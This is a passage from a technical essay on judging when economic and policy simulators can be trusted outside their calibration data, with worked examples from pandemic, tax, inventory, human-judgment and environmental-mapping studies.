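Trott and colleagues emphasize that successful policies respond strongly to vaccination, with stringency falling as more people are vaccinated. The data used for the fit end in November 2020, and in mid-December Hallas and colleagues still described vaccine distribution as only beginning. The calibration data therefore contain no vaccinated populations.

The researchers assumed that 3,000 people per million are vaccinated each day from January 12, 2021, a rate chosen to match the national trend. At that rate, vaccination covers about 32% of the population by April 30 and could reach about 73% by the end of the 540-day training runs. In the simulator, vaccinated people become fully immune and no new variants appear.

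Vaccinated people are present on about 27% of the days in the comparison period and on none in the calibration data. If every day counts equally, the total variation distance between the two state distributions is at least 0.27. For the longer training runs, where the computer learned how to respond to vaccination, the distance is at least 0.45.

Simulating the real policy produces the same gap, because the vaccines arrive on January 12 whatever the governments do. An analyst would miss the gap by comparing the learned policy's simulated states only with the real policy's simulated states, since both include vaccination, and so has to compare them with the data used to fit the model.

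Some evidence could come from elsewhere. Trott and colleagues refer to findings that the common vaccines were more than 95% effective. These findings support their assumption about immunity, but not their assumption that restrictions affect transmission and jobs in the same way once a third of the population is vaccinated. *Untangling the changing impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions and vaccination* uses the Oxford stringency index to study restrictions in Europe from August 2020 onward, across several variants, which is the kind of data needed to evaluate a policy that depends on vaccination. The simulator's forecasts for early 2021 also provide a little evidence, but only about the restrictions that governments chose.

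### Why a sensitivity analysis is a different test

Trott and colleagues did test how their trained policies would perform if the simulator were wrong. They kept the policies fixed and multiplied the effect of stringency on transmission by factors from 0.85 to 1.15, and its effect on unemployment by factors from 0.5 to 1.5. The trained policies still outperformed the real ones in most combinations, except where the changes to the two effects were large.

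This tests whether the policies' advantage survives if the researchers misjudged the size of two effects. A support check shows whether they had any data on those effects in the situations that matter. Suppose transmission falls linearly as stringency rises to 80, but restrictions beyond 80 have no further effect because people ignore them. At a stringency of 100, the true reduction is then 80% of what the straight line predicts. Multiplying the effect by 0.8 would correct the prediction at 100 but make the predictions up to 80 wrong. No single factor corrects this error at every stringency, and data from below 80 would not reveal it.

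A policy with plenty of support in the data can fail a sensitivity analysis if its advantage is small, and one with no support can pass if the analysis does not vary the doubtful assumption. The researchers did not vary how state governments respond to subsidies or how well vaccines work. They also kept the assumption that a given stringency level always has the same effect, although they mention that a second round of strict measures might work less well because people tire of them. The learned policy could itself cause such fatigue by starting with tougher restrictions.

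Trott and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that their model extrapolates to pandemic situations that nobody has observed, and they do not endorse using the learned policies. Salesforce's accompanying post, *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist*, adds that the simulations are not designed to inform real policy. An outside review that the company had commissioned warned that people might apply the simulation to cases it does not cover and that simulations give a "veneer of precision and objectivity".

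### The simulated states depend on the simulator

Checking stringency levels requires knowing how common infections will be when a government chooses each level. This is on record for the real policy, but for the learned policy it comes only from the simulator.

Suppose the simulator is right that tougher restrictions in March sharply reduce infections. Governments then reopen in the summer with few infections, as some real ones did. But if the simulator overestimates the effect, infections will still be common in the summer. Because the learned policy tends strongly to relax restrictions over time regardless of infections, governments may then reopen in the middle of an outbreak. The real states could be unlike anything in the data even though the simulated ones resemble it. The analyst therefore has to trust the simulator's forecasts to measure how far the policy leads from the data, although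 the measurement was meant to test those forecasts.

Searching for the best policy makes this circularity more dangerous. Dann, Mansour and Mohri point out in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) that a simulator can be 99% accurate on average and still fail at one crucial step, which a policy can learn to reach repeatedly. If the error makes the predicted reward too high, a search for high rewards will tend to find that step, while a policy picked at random would have no special tendency to do so.

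Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against policies that expose its errors and collecting new data in the states those policies reach. In their experiments, this made prediction errors in the important regions 1.5 to 2.2 times smaller. A robotics laboratory can collect such data, but a government cannot rerun March 2020 with a different lockdown. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), which also covers later tax simulations with thousands of households, still lists the need for an accurate simulator among the main limits on these methods.

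### Paths agree until the first exit

Even if a simulator's predictions outside the region supported by the data are worthless, it can still give the right probability of leaving that region.

Call a combination of state and action supported if the simulator gives the correct probabilities for what happens next. Start the real process and the simulated one in the same way, and follow the same policy in both. Consider a path that reaches its first unsupported combination at step k. Its probability is

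μ(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀, a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × P(s_k|s_{k−1}, a_{k−1}) × π(a_k|s_k)

As before, μ and π give the probabilities of the starting state and of each action, while P gives the probability of the next state. The policy is the same in both processes, so only the P terms could differ, but each describes a move from a supported combination, where the simulator is right. The path therefore has the same probability in the simulation as in reality. Adding the probabilities of all such paths gives the probability that the first exit occurs at step k, and adding over k gives the probability of ever leaving.

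Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) use this idea in *MOReL* to learn policies from a fixed dataset. They classify each combination of state and action as known or unknown, and end a simulated path with a large penalty when it reaches an unknown one. They prove that a policy's score in this pessimistic simulator can exceed its real score only by an allowance for errors in the known region and in the starting states. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also ends paths at the edge of the region the data support, but without the large penalty.

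Even a small chance of leaving the region covered by the data adds up over many periods. If the chance is 1% per period, as in the economy whose government gambled 1% of the time, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, of paths have left after 100 periods. Over the 404 days of the pandemic comparison, a 1% daily chance would lead 98% of paths to leave. To keep that share below 10%, the daily chance would have to be below about 0.026%.

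The exit probability also puts bounds on average welfare. Suppose welfare is always between 0 and 1, and the simulator predicts an average of 0.8 inside the supported region. With a 1% chance of exit each period, the average path spends 79% of the first 50 periods inside. If welfare is 0 after every exit, the overall average is 0.79 × 0.8, or 0.63. If it is 1 after every exit, the average is 0.84. A rival policy with average welfare of 0.75 could therefore be better or worse.

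If the learned policy achieved its predicted welfare on every day inside the supported region and zero welfare on every day outside it, spending 18 of the 404 days outside would be enough to cancel the 4.7% gain. In this simulation, every path leaves the calibration data on January 12, when vaccinations begin. An analyst can extend the supported region beyond that date only by relying on other evidence for the assumptions about vaccination.

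### Where the argument fails

The argument assumes that the simulator is exactly right inside the supported region. Kidambi and colleagues show that if its probabilities for the next state are off by at most α in total variation distance, the chance that the real and simulated paths have separated after t periods is at most 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. With α = 0.001, this limit is 33% after 404 days, so the estimated exit probability could be wrong by up to 33 percentage points. A simulator that accounts for only 39% of the variation in deaths in its own calibration period may have errors much larger than 0.001.

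The simulator can also be inaccurate where there are many observations nearby. If people became more cautious whenever governments tightened restrictions, it could exaggerate the effect of restrictions even at the most common stringency levels. It would then predict too few infections from the start, and possibly too few exits. Kidambi and colleagues avoid this problem by counting a combination as known only if someone can guarantee that the model is accurate there. Nobody could guarantee that for a pandemic from records of deaths and restrictions alone.

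A path can also leave the supported region in ways that the recorded variables don't capture. A new variant, or a population that stops following the rules, changes what happens next even if infections, unemployment and stringency all have values seen in the data. The simulator has no variable for such a change, so the simulated path stays inside the region.

A low exit probability is therefore weak reassurance, since it may be low only because the simulator omits ways things could go wrong. A high exit probability, like a large distance between state distributions, is harder to dismiss.

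Data from more places can enlarge the supported region, since other countries may have tried strict measures at infection rates where American states did not. Abdollahi, Mohammadi and colleagues trained a later pandemic-policy system on data from 186 countries and report that it can outperform the average government response "within our model constraints". Data from other countries help only to the extent that the same restriction has similar effects in different countries.

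## Simulated taxpayers and households: which data does "calibrated" refer to?

The 2021 pandemic simulator combined relationships fitted to data with an assumed response to subsidies. Tax simulators often contain the same mixture, and researchers usually call the result "calibrated". In *TaxAI* (2023), for example, households start with assets taken from a 2022 survey of American families, but the researchers simply assigned a value to the parameter that determines how working hours respond to pay. A tax policy later learned in this calibrated environment produced, according to Rawat, a nineteen-fold gain in output per person over the 2022 U.S. tax schedule, which is far beyond the effect of any real tax reform.

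"Calibrated" can refer to three kinds of data. *Level data* record what people earn, spend or own. *Response data* record how people change their behavior when something such as their take-home pay changes. *Policy data* record the rules in force at the time. Each kind has its own support, so a survey can cover every income from zero to $10 million and still include only one tax schedule.

### A hundred language-model workers

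*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates 100 workers, with a language model making each worker's decisions. Each worker has a skill, defined as income per hour worked, and a persona, such as a 32-year-old startup founder who resents high taxes. The worker chooses to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. Another language-model agent, the planner, sets the rates for the seven U.S. income-tax brackets, lets the workers adapt for 128 steps (a "tax year"), and then changes the rates. The workers share the tax revenue equally.

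Karten and colleagues fitted the skills to incomes in the 2023 American Community Survey. If everybody works 40 hours a week, the simulated incomes closely match the real distribution. The researchers did not use data to estimate how hours respond to taxes. That response depends on a utility function whose parameters they set, on personas that a language model wrote, and on the language model that plays the workers.

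The planner's schedule raised simulated welfare by 93% over the 2024 U.S. rates. It flattened the rates in the first four brackets and lowered the top rate by 5 percentage points. The researchers then searched a grid of schedules and found one with a gain of 114%.

Much of the 93% gain could come from an assumed penalty for dissatisfaction with the tax system. A worker's utility rises with after-tax income, falls with hours worked, and drops by a fixed amount if the worker is dissatisfied. One simulated entrepreneur, for instance, is satisfied when keeping at least 65% of the next dollar and paying less than 25% in tax overall. A language model sized the penalty so that one badly set bracket halves a worker's utility. Removing the penalty therefore doubles that worker's utility, even if income and hours stay the same. For the one worker the study follows in detail, the final schedule removed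 almost the whole penalty. Karten and colleagues do not report how much of the overall gain came from satisfaction rather than income or leisure.

They also compared the planner with economist Emmanuel Saez's formula, which derives tax rates partly from how strongly incomes respond to taxation. In a version with three brackets, they estimated that response from the simulated workers, and the formula beat the planner. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, found the opposite ranking in a simulation of 50 language-model households. The studies differ in their goals and simulated populations, and the ranking may depend on either. In both, the comparison tests how well the planner searches, not whether the simulated people behave like real taxpayers.

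In another experiment, the workers elect the planner. Karten and colleagues suggest that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules evolve with the economy. But the critique is about how people respond to new rules, and in this experiment the same assumed preferences determine that response whoever wins.

### Same incomes, different elasticities

The *elasticity of labor supply* is the percentage by which hours rise when the share of an extra dollar that workers keep rises by 1%. Suppose two populations both earn 100 under a flat tax of 30%, but one has an elasticity of 0.1 and the other 0.8. If hourly wages stay fixed and the tax rate changes to t, income becomes

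100 × [(1 − t)/0.7]^elasticity

| Tax rate | Income, elasticity 0.1 | Revenue | Income, elasticity 0.8 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 100 | 30 |
| 35% | 99.3 | 34.7 | 94.2 | 33.0 |
| 50% | 96.7 | 48.3 | 76.4 | 38.2 |
| 70% | 91.9 | 64.3 | 50.8 | 35.5 |

Raising the tax rate from 50% to 70% increases revenue by a third in the first population and reduces it in the second. Revenue peaks at a rate of 1/(1 + elasticity), which is 91% for the first and 56% for the second. The two populations have the same incomes at a rate of 30%, so no amount of income data collected at that rate could distinguish them.

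The utility function in Karten and colleagues' study shows why. It subtracts ψl^δ for working l hours, where ψ and δ are parameters. If utility otherwise rises one for one with after-tax income, a worker with skill s stops adding hours when

s(1 − t) = ψδl^(δ−1)

The elasticity is then 1/(δ − 1), which is 0.1 when δ is 11 and 0.8 when δ is 2.25. For either value, an analyst can choose ψ so that the worker works 40 hours at today's tax rate. The match with census incomes therefore provides no information about δ. TaxAI's assigned parameter corresponds to a δ of 3, or an elasticity of 0.5.

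*Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues) uses a sample of human choices to correct a language model's choices before estimating how demand responds. In a large survey experiment, fitting the correction to only 10% of the original data reduced the error of the estimates. A similar correction for taxes would need data on people who had faced different tax rates.

### Households learned from surveys

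In *Economic World Model*, Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026) do use data on changes in behavior. They trained neural networks on the U.S. Consumer Expenditure Survey, which interviews the same households several times. Each network takes a household's earlier spending or working hours and predicts the change by a later interview. The training data cover 2014–2018 and the test data 2020–2024. They then linked these households to equations for firms, banks and the government, which they tuned to national figures for 2015–2019.

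| Result in the test data | Consumption | Hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between predicted and observed levels | 94.9% | 78.0% |
| Overlap between predicted and observed changes | 90.9% | 73.3% |
| Error in predicting each household's change | 0.88 | 0.94 |

The overlap is 1 minus the total variation distance, computed on binned values, so the distance for consumption levels is only 0.051. In the last row, a model that predicted the average change for every household would score 1. Based on the squared errors, the networks account for about 22% of the variation in households' consumption changes and 11% of the variation in their changes in hours.

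The levels match partly because each prediction starts from what the household was already spending. A model that predicted no change would probably also reproduce the distribution of spending fairly well. The overlap can also be high when the predicted response is wrong. Among households whose income had fallen, the overlap for changes in consumption was 87.3%, but the predicted median drop was more than twice the observed one. For working hours, the networks also produced far too few people without work (7.0%, compared with 24.1% in the survey).

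The national forecasts have a similar weakness. When Mi and colleagues restarted the model from the latest annual figures, its one-year forecasts of output, consumption and productive capital for 2024 were all within 0.8% of the actual levels. But output usually grows by only 2–3% a year, so even a forecast of no growth would be fairly close. In a run that started in 2014 and received no updates, the model missed the 2020 contraction. Its typical error for annual output growth in 2020–2024 was 2.71 percentage points, about the same as the 2.66 points of an older life-cycle model.

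The model did better once the researchers supplied the shock themselves. They cut hours by 8% from their planned level in 2020 and then removed the cut. In 2021, simulated output grew by 5.2%, compared with 6.1% in reality, but simulated consumption grew by only 3.1%, compared with 8.5%.

### Where the extra 10% of GDP comes from

Mi and colleagues then asked a language model to choose taxes that would maximize GDP. One version chose directly, while the other first tested candidate policies in the Economic World Model. In a scenario with an epidemic in 2020, the second version achieved 10.29% higher simulated GDP by 2025. Without the epidemic, the gain was 8.89%.

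These gains are relative to an unaided language model, not to actual U.S. policy. The simulator that helped choose the policies also scored them, so part of the gain may come from exploiting the simulator's errors, the danger Dann and colleagues describe.

Almost all of the extra output comes from longer hours. In the epidemic scenario, simulated hours were 15.28% higher. Under a standard production function with a capital share of one third, and with capital unchanged, this would raise output by 9.9% (1.1528^(2/3) ≈ 1.099). The 10.29% output gain therefore depends mainly on how hours respond to taxes, and the household networks predict hours least accurately.

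The survey does not isolate that response. People who work more also earn more, so hours and income tend to rise together even when taxes stay the same. A network that imitates the survey could reproduce this pattern as if higher take-home pay caused longer hours, and so predict longer hours after any tax cut. Mi and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons of group responses do not by themselves identify causal effects.

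Policy data are scarcer still. The model's equations come from EconGym, an economic simulator. *EconGym* (Mi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains that individual behavior could be calibrated but the effects of government interventions could not, because few good public datasets record both a policy and how people responded to it. The years used to train the household networks include one major change in federal income-tax rates, the cut that took effect in 2018. Like the CARES Act payments, it applied to the whole country at once, so it left no comparison group.

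### Were the chosen policies close to past ones?

The planner in the LLM Economist lowered the top rate from the statutory 37% to about 32%. That is below every top rate from 1993 to 2018, although the rate was 28% from 1988 to 1990. The planner also flattened the first four rates, which are 10%, 12%, 22% and 24% in U.S. law. The 2023 census data come from a year with a single federal schedule, so any new combination of rates is outside the policy data, even if each new rate is close to one that some taxpayers already face.

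The distance is harder to judge for the Economic World Model. Its income tax has two parameters, a level τ and a progressivity ξ. Mi and colleagues report that the language model with access to the simulator generally chose lower values of both than the one without access, but they plot the values without listing them. Because this compares one language model's choices with another's, it does not show whether the policies were close to past U.S. law.

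To compare such policies with past schedules, an analyst has to convert the parameters into tax rates. If income i is measured in multiples of the average, the tax on an extra dollar is

1 − (1 − τ) × i^(−ξ)

Suppose τ is 0.30 and ξ is 0.15. Somebody with an average income then pays 30% on an extra dollar, and somebody with ten times the average pays 50%. Lowering both parameters by 0.10 cuts the first person's rate by 10 points, to 20%, and the second person's by about 22 points, to 29%.

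Mi and colleagues give exact figures for government debt, which in one experiment reaches 180% of GDP in 2018, compared with 105% on the reference path. Consumption rises in both the Economic World Model and the older life-cycle model, but output rises by 0.1% in the first and falls by 0.5% in the second. The effect on output therefore depends on the model at this debt level, which is far outside the calibration data, and Mi and colleagues say that the comparison cannot establish which model is correct.

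### Twenty points at a time

Karten and colleagues let the planner change each bracket's rate by at most 20 percentage points per tax year, to avoid unrealistically large moves. This rule limits how far each new schedule can lie from the current one in parameter space, and the workers can adapt before the next change.

However, the box moves with the policy. A rate of 37% can rise to 57%, 77% and then 97% in three tax years, and a standard run of 3,000 steps covers 23 tax years. After five changes, the limit on each change alone allows any rate between 0% and 100%. A limit of 5 points would only slow the rise to 97%, which would then take 12 tax years. Trust region methods have the same weakness when they measure each new policy's distance from the previous one.

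The researchers could keep the planner near the data by measuring each change from the observed schedule instead, so that no rate ever moves more than 20 points from its 2024 value. Even then, the planner could raise all seven rates by 20 points at once, which would take another fifth of everybody's taxable income. The rule also wouldn't prevent sudden reactions to small changes. The entrepreneur who wants to keep 65% of the next dollar may be satisfied at a 35% rate and dissatisfied at 36%.

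A step limit is more useful to a real government than to the simulated planner, because each real step produces data on how taxpayers respond. In the example with two populations, raising the rate from 30% to 50% would show whether income fell to 97 or to 76 before the government had to decide about 70%. A rise to 35% would be safer but less informative, since an ordinary recession could hide the difference between 99 and 94. The simulated planner can take all 23 steps without producing any evidence about real taxpayers, because the same assumptions determine the workers' response at every step.

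## Simulators checked against what happened under a new policy

A distance measure is most useful if predictions get worse as the distance grows. King and Zeng's theorem doesn't establish this, because it only limits how far two models' predictions can differ. Testing it requires records of what happened after somebody adopted a new policy. Two studies from 2026 compared a simulator's predictions with such records, but neither measured how far the new policies were from the data. Studies of environmental maps measured both distance and error, but mostly with artificial data.

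### Ordering policies at a large retailer

*Forecasting from Counterfactual Simulator Rollouts* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) tested an inventory simulator on two policies for ordering stock. The first deployment lasted a year and covered about 20,000 products, randomly assigned to the new policy or the old "baseline" one. A later deployment of the second policy lasted three months and covered about 100,000 products.

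The researchers fitted the simulator to earlier data. For the test, they gave it each week's real starting stock and the real demand, prices and delivery times. Its predictions of total weekly deliveries were off by 13.2% on average in the first deployment and 11.8% in the second. For individual products in the first deployment, the fit varied a lot:

| Quantity | Slope of real on simulated values | R² |
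|---|---|---|
| Orders | 0.70–0.71 | 0.24 |
| Deliveries | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Stock | 0.90–0.91 | 0.81 |
| Sales | 0.99–1.00 | 0.92 |

A slope of 1 would mean the simulated values had the right scale. Stock fits well partly because, under any policy, new stock equals old stock plus deliveries minus sales. When the researchers put real orders, deliveries and sales into that rule, it reproduced real stock with an R² of 0.95. The parts of the simulator learned from data were weaker.

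The simulator also did better because it restarted from real stock levels every week. When it ran continuously, the R² for deliveries fell from 0.47 to 0.12. An analyst evaluating an untried policy has no real states to restart from.

Wang and colleagues also simulated the new policy for the products that had stayed on the baseline. The simulation matched reality better for products that had actually followed the new policy. This does not show that the simulator gets worse as a policy moves further from the calibration data, because the baseline products followed one policy in reality and another in the simulation. The researchers caution that part of the gap is the effect of the policies themselves, which even a perfect simulator would show. It would be cleaner to simulate each group under its own policy. Since products were assigned to the groups at random, a larger error under the new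 policy would then suggest that the change of policy caused it.

A comparison of forecasting models gives a better hint. A model trained on real data from earlier policies had average errors of 15–16% in the first deployment and 25–28% in the second. The same type of model trained on simulations of the new policy had average errors of 12–15% and 9–15%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the second policy differed more from its predecessors. That would fit the idea that distance causes error, but inferring the distance from the errors would be circular. Three months also give only about a dozen weekly forecasts.

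The random assignment also made it possible to check the simulator's assumption that a store's orders do not affect demand or suppliers' delivery times. Demand and delivery times both differed slightly between the two groups, so the new policy may have changed how customers or suppliers behaved. The term B in the inequality for state distributions measures this kind of change.

### Explanations optimized against a simulator

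In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge whether short texts were written by a human or by AI. Each text came with a language model's explanation, which listed features to look for but did not give the answer. A policy here is a way of writing explanations. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions made with explanations from three commercial models, and trained a simulator to predict how people would answer.

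They then trained four new policies and tested them on people in 11,774 trials. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| What the training rewarded | Predicted | Observed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions by the simulated people | 71.2% | 63.7% | +7.5 |
| Correct decisions in a second simulator, trained on a language model's decisions | 55.1% | 55.1% | 0.0 |
| Correct answers by the model itself | 48.4% | 54.7% | −6.3 |
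| Explanations that people prefer | 51.4% | 54.3% | −2.9 |

Splitting the trials by whether a human or an AI wrote the text gives eight groups. The predicted share of "human" answers was off by 4.5 percentage points on average, and Shu and colleagues say the predictions closely track the real responses.

This is less impressive when compared with a simple benchmark, which assumes that people keep answering "human" as often as they did in the original data (for 61.2% of the human-written texts and 58.8% of the AI-written ones). The benchmark's average error across the eight groups is 5.7 points. The simulator's error was smaller than the benchmark's for the first policy in the table (7.5 points compared with more than 12) and the second (1.4 compared with 3.8), larger for the third (6.3 compared with 3.6), and about the same for the fourth.

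The simulator correctly identified the first policy as the best, but it predicted a 16-point lead over the second policy, and the real lead was 9 points. The first policy was the only one trained to score well in this simulator, and the only one whose results the simulator overestimated. A search for high predicted scores tends to find explanations that the simulator overrates, as Dann and colleagues warn.

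An ordinary test had not revealed the problem. On the 20% of texts held out from training, the average error in the predicted difference between two explanations of the same text was close to zero. But these explanations came from the same three commercial models as the training data, so the test contained nothing like the optimized explanations.

The share of explanations that pointed toward AI authorship gives a rough idea of how far each policy had moved from the original data. The researchers used a language model to judge whether each explanation of an AI-written text pointed toward AI or human authorship. Under the first policy, 81.4% pointed toward AI, compared with less than 40% under each of the others. In the original data, people were right about 65.3% of AI-written texts when the explanation pointed toward AI, 37.3% when it pointed toward a human, and 41.2% overall, which implies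 that about 14% of the explanations pointed toward AI. The total variation distance between the first policy's explanations of AI-written texts and the original ones is therefore at least about 0.67.

The policy that had moved furthest by this measure also had the largest error, but the third policy in the table had moved much less and had an error almost as large, in the opposite direction. Four policies and one feature are too few to establish a relationship.

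The same feature also allows a prediction without the simulator. Weighting the original accuracies by the first policy's shares gives 0.814 × 65.3 + 0.186 × 37.3 = 60.1% for AI-written texts. The observed figure was 60.7%, and the simulator had predicted 69.4%. For the other three policies, the calculation gives at most 48.5%, and the observed figures were between 45.0% and 48.2%. The close match may be partly luck, but the training had searched for explanations that scored well in the simulator, not in this calculation, so it had less opportunity to exploit the calculation's errors.

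The errors in the two studies are not directly comparable, since one is a percentage of deliveries and the other is in percentage points. The inventory simulator was most accurate where a bookkeeping rule holds under every policy, which may explain why those predictions held up better than its others. The simulator of human decisions did worst on the policy trained to maximize its predictions, and that training may explain the larger error.

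### Changes that the current policy's data cannot reveal

A simulator can also become outdated. *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzes what happens when conditions change after calibration and an operator updates the simulator only with data from the current policy. For example, if a store always orders ten cans and sells out, its sales data don't show whether it would have sold twenty.

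If two possible worlds differ only in the outcome of an action that the policy never takes, they produce identical records, so more data from the same policy cannot distinguish them. That data also won't change the simulator's prediction for the untried action unless the simulator links that action to one the policy does take.

The resulting loss can grow with the square of time. Suppose a large order at first earns $10 a week less than a small one, and its profit rises by $1 for every week in which the store places small orders. The profit from small orders stays the same, so a store that places only small orders doesn't notice the change. Over 110 weeks, the best plan is to switch to large orders after 60 weeks and earn an extra $50 a week for the remaining 50, or $2,500. Over 210 weeks, the best plan is to switch after 110 weeks and earn an extra $100 a week for the remaining 100, or $10,000.

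Detecting such a change requires trying the action, which costs money if nothing has changed. Parikh and colleagues prove that the probability of trying the action at least once must be no smaller than the test's chance of detecting a real change minus its chance of a false alarm. For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the store must have at least a 75% chance of trying the large order. If each try loses at least $1,000 when nothing has changed, the expected cost is at least $750.

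The outcome of an untried action can sometimes be predicted from the outcomes of actions already tried. Suppose a vending machine holds ten cans, and daily demand is either 4 or 20. If sales average 7 cans a day, demand must be 20 on half of all days, so the operator can calculate how many cans a larger machine would sell. If demand can also be 10, the machine sells out whether demand is 10 or 20, and the operator cannot tell from its sales how common each is.

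Parikh and colleagues find that an experiment can be worth its cost when the existing data don't show which action is best, or when conditions keep changing and the updated simulator lags behind. The gain is roughly the number of units times the number of remaining periods times the better action's advantage per unit per period. With 1,000 machines, 300 days left and an advantage of 10 cents per machine per day, the gain is $30,000, minus any losses while the operation adjusts. If every explanation consistent with the data leads to the same best action, an experiment adds cost without improving the choice.

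They also simulated 999 vending machines for 1,024 days. When stocking mistakes were cheap, no strategy improved on the original policy by more than about 3%. When mistakes were expensive and demand changed at only a few machines, updating the simulator was usually enough. When mistakes were expensive and a hidden change affected many machines, the median gain was 72% with experiments and 51% with updating alone. If nothing had changed, the experiments usually lost about 2% of the original policy's value, while two methods that kept trying other actions on all machines lost between 16% and 96%.

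The simulator was useful for deciding whether to experiment and for estimating the cost. But in the setting where mistakes were expensive and changes were widespread, using it to choose among possible experiments did no better than choosing at random.

These results assume many similar units that do not affect one another. A government can try a subsidy in a few regions, but a central bank cannot set a different policy rate for a sample of households.

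A distance measure can miss this kind of change. If the calibration data include many large orders from before demand changed, the density ratio for a large order may be close to 1 even though the recorded outcomes are out of date.

### Error and distance on environmental maps

Ecologists often measure something at a limited number of sites and use a model to predict it everywhere else from climate data. Meyer and Pebesma (2021), in *Predicting into unknown space?*, propose a distance measure for deciding where such predictions are reliable. They scale each climate variable by its standard deviation and weight it by its importance in the model. They then divide the distance from a new location to the nearest training point by the average distance between pairs of training points. All these distances are between climate values, not places on the map.

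The measure was tested on 972 artificial prediction tasks across Europe, each with 25 to 100 training points. Because the tasks were artificial, the true value was known everywhere. In one task examined closely, the correlation between distance and absolute error was 0.71. The typical error was 0.07 within the distance cut-off and 0.44 beyond it, for values from 0 to 1. Disagreement among the parts of the model, a common measure of uncertainty, did not match the pattern of the true errors.

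Within the cut-off, distance was much less informative. Across the 972 tasks, the errors that Meyer and Pebesma predicted from distance explained an average of only 21% of the variation in the true errors.

The number of nearby observations can help. Schumacher, Knoth and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of local training data point densities*, counted the training points within the cut-off distance of each new location, much as King and Zeng counted nearby wars. They tested both measures on two artificial maps of Europe:

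| Training points | R² using distance to the nearest point | R² using the number of nearby points |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| In clusters | 0.40 | 0.71 |

These figures compare predicted and true errors averaged over groups of locations, so errors at individual locations would be harder to predict.

The relationship is probably weaker in most real applications. The artificial values depended exactly on the climate variables, so gaps in the data caused most of the errors. With real data, missing variables and noise also cause errors, as both studies acknowledge. The rule linking climate to the outcome was also the same everywhere on the map, but a new policy can change how people respond.

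Some predictions far from the data will still be accurate. For example, a model that predicts a constant value beyond its last data point will be right if the true value happens to level off there.

### Choosing a cut-off

In a 2020 preprint of the same study, Meyer and Pebesma tried six cut-offs. They chose the one for which the average error inside the cut-off matched the error from *cross-validation*, which means repeatedly holding out part of the data, fitting the model to the rest and predicting the held-out part. The chosen cut-off was the 95th percentile of the distances between held-out points and the nearest points used for fitting. They recommended it with reservations because all the simulations had a similar design.

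The 2021 version instead uses the largest such distance after removing outliers. A distance is an outlier if it exceeds the 75th percentile by more than 1.5 times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles are 0.1 and 0.3, any distance above 0.3 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.6 is an outlier.

Both rules depend on how the researchers hold out data. In one example, Meyer and Pebesma placed 500 training points in 50 tight clusters. When they held out random points, most had close neighbors in the remaining data. The estimated error was 0.019, but the cut-off excluded most of the map. Holding out whole clusters raised the estimated error to 0.036 and considerably enlarged the area within the cut-off. The true errors within the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, roughly in line with the estimates.

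An analyst can also set the cut-off by choosing the largest acceptable error and finding the distance at which prediction error reaches it. *Multiple cross-validation* tests longer distances by holding out larger and larger groups of similar points. As *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) explains, this usually raises the cut-off, because it checks predictions farther from the data. The cut-off still cannot exceed the longest distance tested.

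### Holding out whole policies

Suppose the data for calibrating a model include ten years with a 35% tax rate and ten with a 45% rate. If an analyst holds out random years, the model can predict a 45% year from other 45% years. Holding out all the 45% years tests whether the model can predict the effects of a rate absent from its calibration data.

To test a distance measure, an analyst can remove all data from one policy, refit the simulator to the rest, and calculate how far the removed policy is from the remaining data. The analyst then compares the simulator's predictions for that policy with what happened. A sound test would repeat this for every policy on record and plot the prediction errors against the distances to show whether the measure helps predict error.

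The analyst should calibrate the simulator and calculate the distance before looking at the results, using only information available before the policy began. If the distance measure compares states, it has to use simulated ones. Measuring the simulator's error under a familiar policy in the same period also helps, because a recession could make every prediction worse, whatever the policy.

Each policy counts as one observation in this test, however many people or products it covers. If the errors and distances are unrelated, the chance that they still rank the policies in exactly the same order is 1 in 24 with four policies and 1 in 120 with five. Countries rarely have many comparable national reforms, so analysts may have to combine data from several countries or regions, which adds differences unrelated to the policies.

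If analysts plan to use a simulator to search for the best policy, the test should include policies found by such a search. In Shu and colleagues' results, errors for policies trained in other ways would not have revealed how much the simulator overestimated the policy optimized against it. The direction of each error matters too, because averaging positive and negative errors could hide this bias.

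The acceptable error depends on the decision. Suppose a tax simulator's revenue predictions for five held-out reforms, at distances of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, are off by 2%, 3%, 3%, 6% and 11%. A finance ministry that needs errors below 5% might set the maximum distance at 1.5. If the ministry only wants to know whether a reform would raise revenue, and the simulator predicts an increase of 30%, an error of 11% would not change the answer. The test provides no evidence about the size of the error for a proposal at a distance of 6.
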